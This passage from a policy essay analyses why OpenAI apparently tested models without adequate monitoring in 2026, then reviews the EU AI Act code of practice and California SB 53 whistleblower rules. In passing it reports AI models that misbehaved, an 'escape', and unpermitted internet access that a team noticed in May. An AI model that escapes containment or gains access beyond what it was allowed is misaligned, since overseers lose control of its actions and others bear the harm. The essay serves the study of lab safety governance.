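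OpenAI changed course after July, holding back its largest training run and cancelling a release even though its rivals had not slowed down. This suggests that competition alone does not determine how much security a laboratory can maintain. OpenAI acted partly because everyone there could now see what the models were able to do. Carrying on had also become riskier, since the White House was asking questions and Alabama's attorney general had sent a subpoena. The evidence doesn't show how much each influence contributed.

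Competition and ignorance also reinforce each other. A team in a hurry skips monitoring, so it never learns what it missed, and its clean record then seems to justify skipping monitoring again. A laboratory also bears all the losses from a delay, while other companies, such as Hugging Face, bear some of the harm from an escape. That would push a laboratory towards too little security even if its leaders fully understood the risk.

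Some people defend speed on security grounds. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI (quoted in Willison, 2026), though he adds that racing ahead at all costs seems absurd given the stakes. Schneier also argues, in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, that defenders need the most capable models. Both may well be right, but their argument is about how fast to build models and doesn't justify testing them without monitoring.

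On balance, pressure to release probably explains why OpenAI's executives rejected the warnings, while ignorance explains more of what went wrong after the models began to misbehave. A laboratory that fixed only one of these problems would still be exposed to the other.

### What the law asks of a laboratory's culture

The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced models to adopt a safety framework since August 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply, goes further and calls for a "healthy risk culture". In the code's examples of such a culture, leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff, and staff can challenge decisions about serious risks. The people who assess those risks have enough independence, and incentives that don't reward recklessness. Anonymous surveys show that employees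 know how to raise concerns and feel able to do so. The company acts on reports, tells workers every year about its whistleblower policy, and does not punish anyone who takes well-founded information about serious risks to the authorities.

The surveys are the most useful item, because a company can repeat them and compare the results. But the code gives these items only as examples, and most of them are easier to write down than to verify. OpenAI said it had internal channels for safety concerns, and the two employees said it dismissed theirs, but both statements can be true. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework that covers loss of control and incident response and is designed to match the EU code and California's law. At about the same time, one of its teams noticed the unpermitted internet access.

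California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives enforceable rights to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees are protected when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate. The law also forbids contracts that prevent protected disclosures. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, current and former OpenAI employees complained in 2024 that the company used restrictive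 non-disparagement agreements to keep people quiet.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone who uses it gets a monthly update on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors see the reports at least every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

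These rules could have helped the two employees who warned about monitoring, if their jobs qualified and the danger they described was serious enough. Had they used the channel, they would at least have been entitled to regular answers. An ML developer who notices something odd in a test may not be covered, and a worry about a leaked key or a widely readable repository will rarely amount to a catastrophic risk. SB 53 also doesn't help when nobody recognises a warning as one. No one has reported that the team that saw the internet access in May was afraid to speak up, or that OpenAI silenced it.
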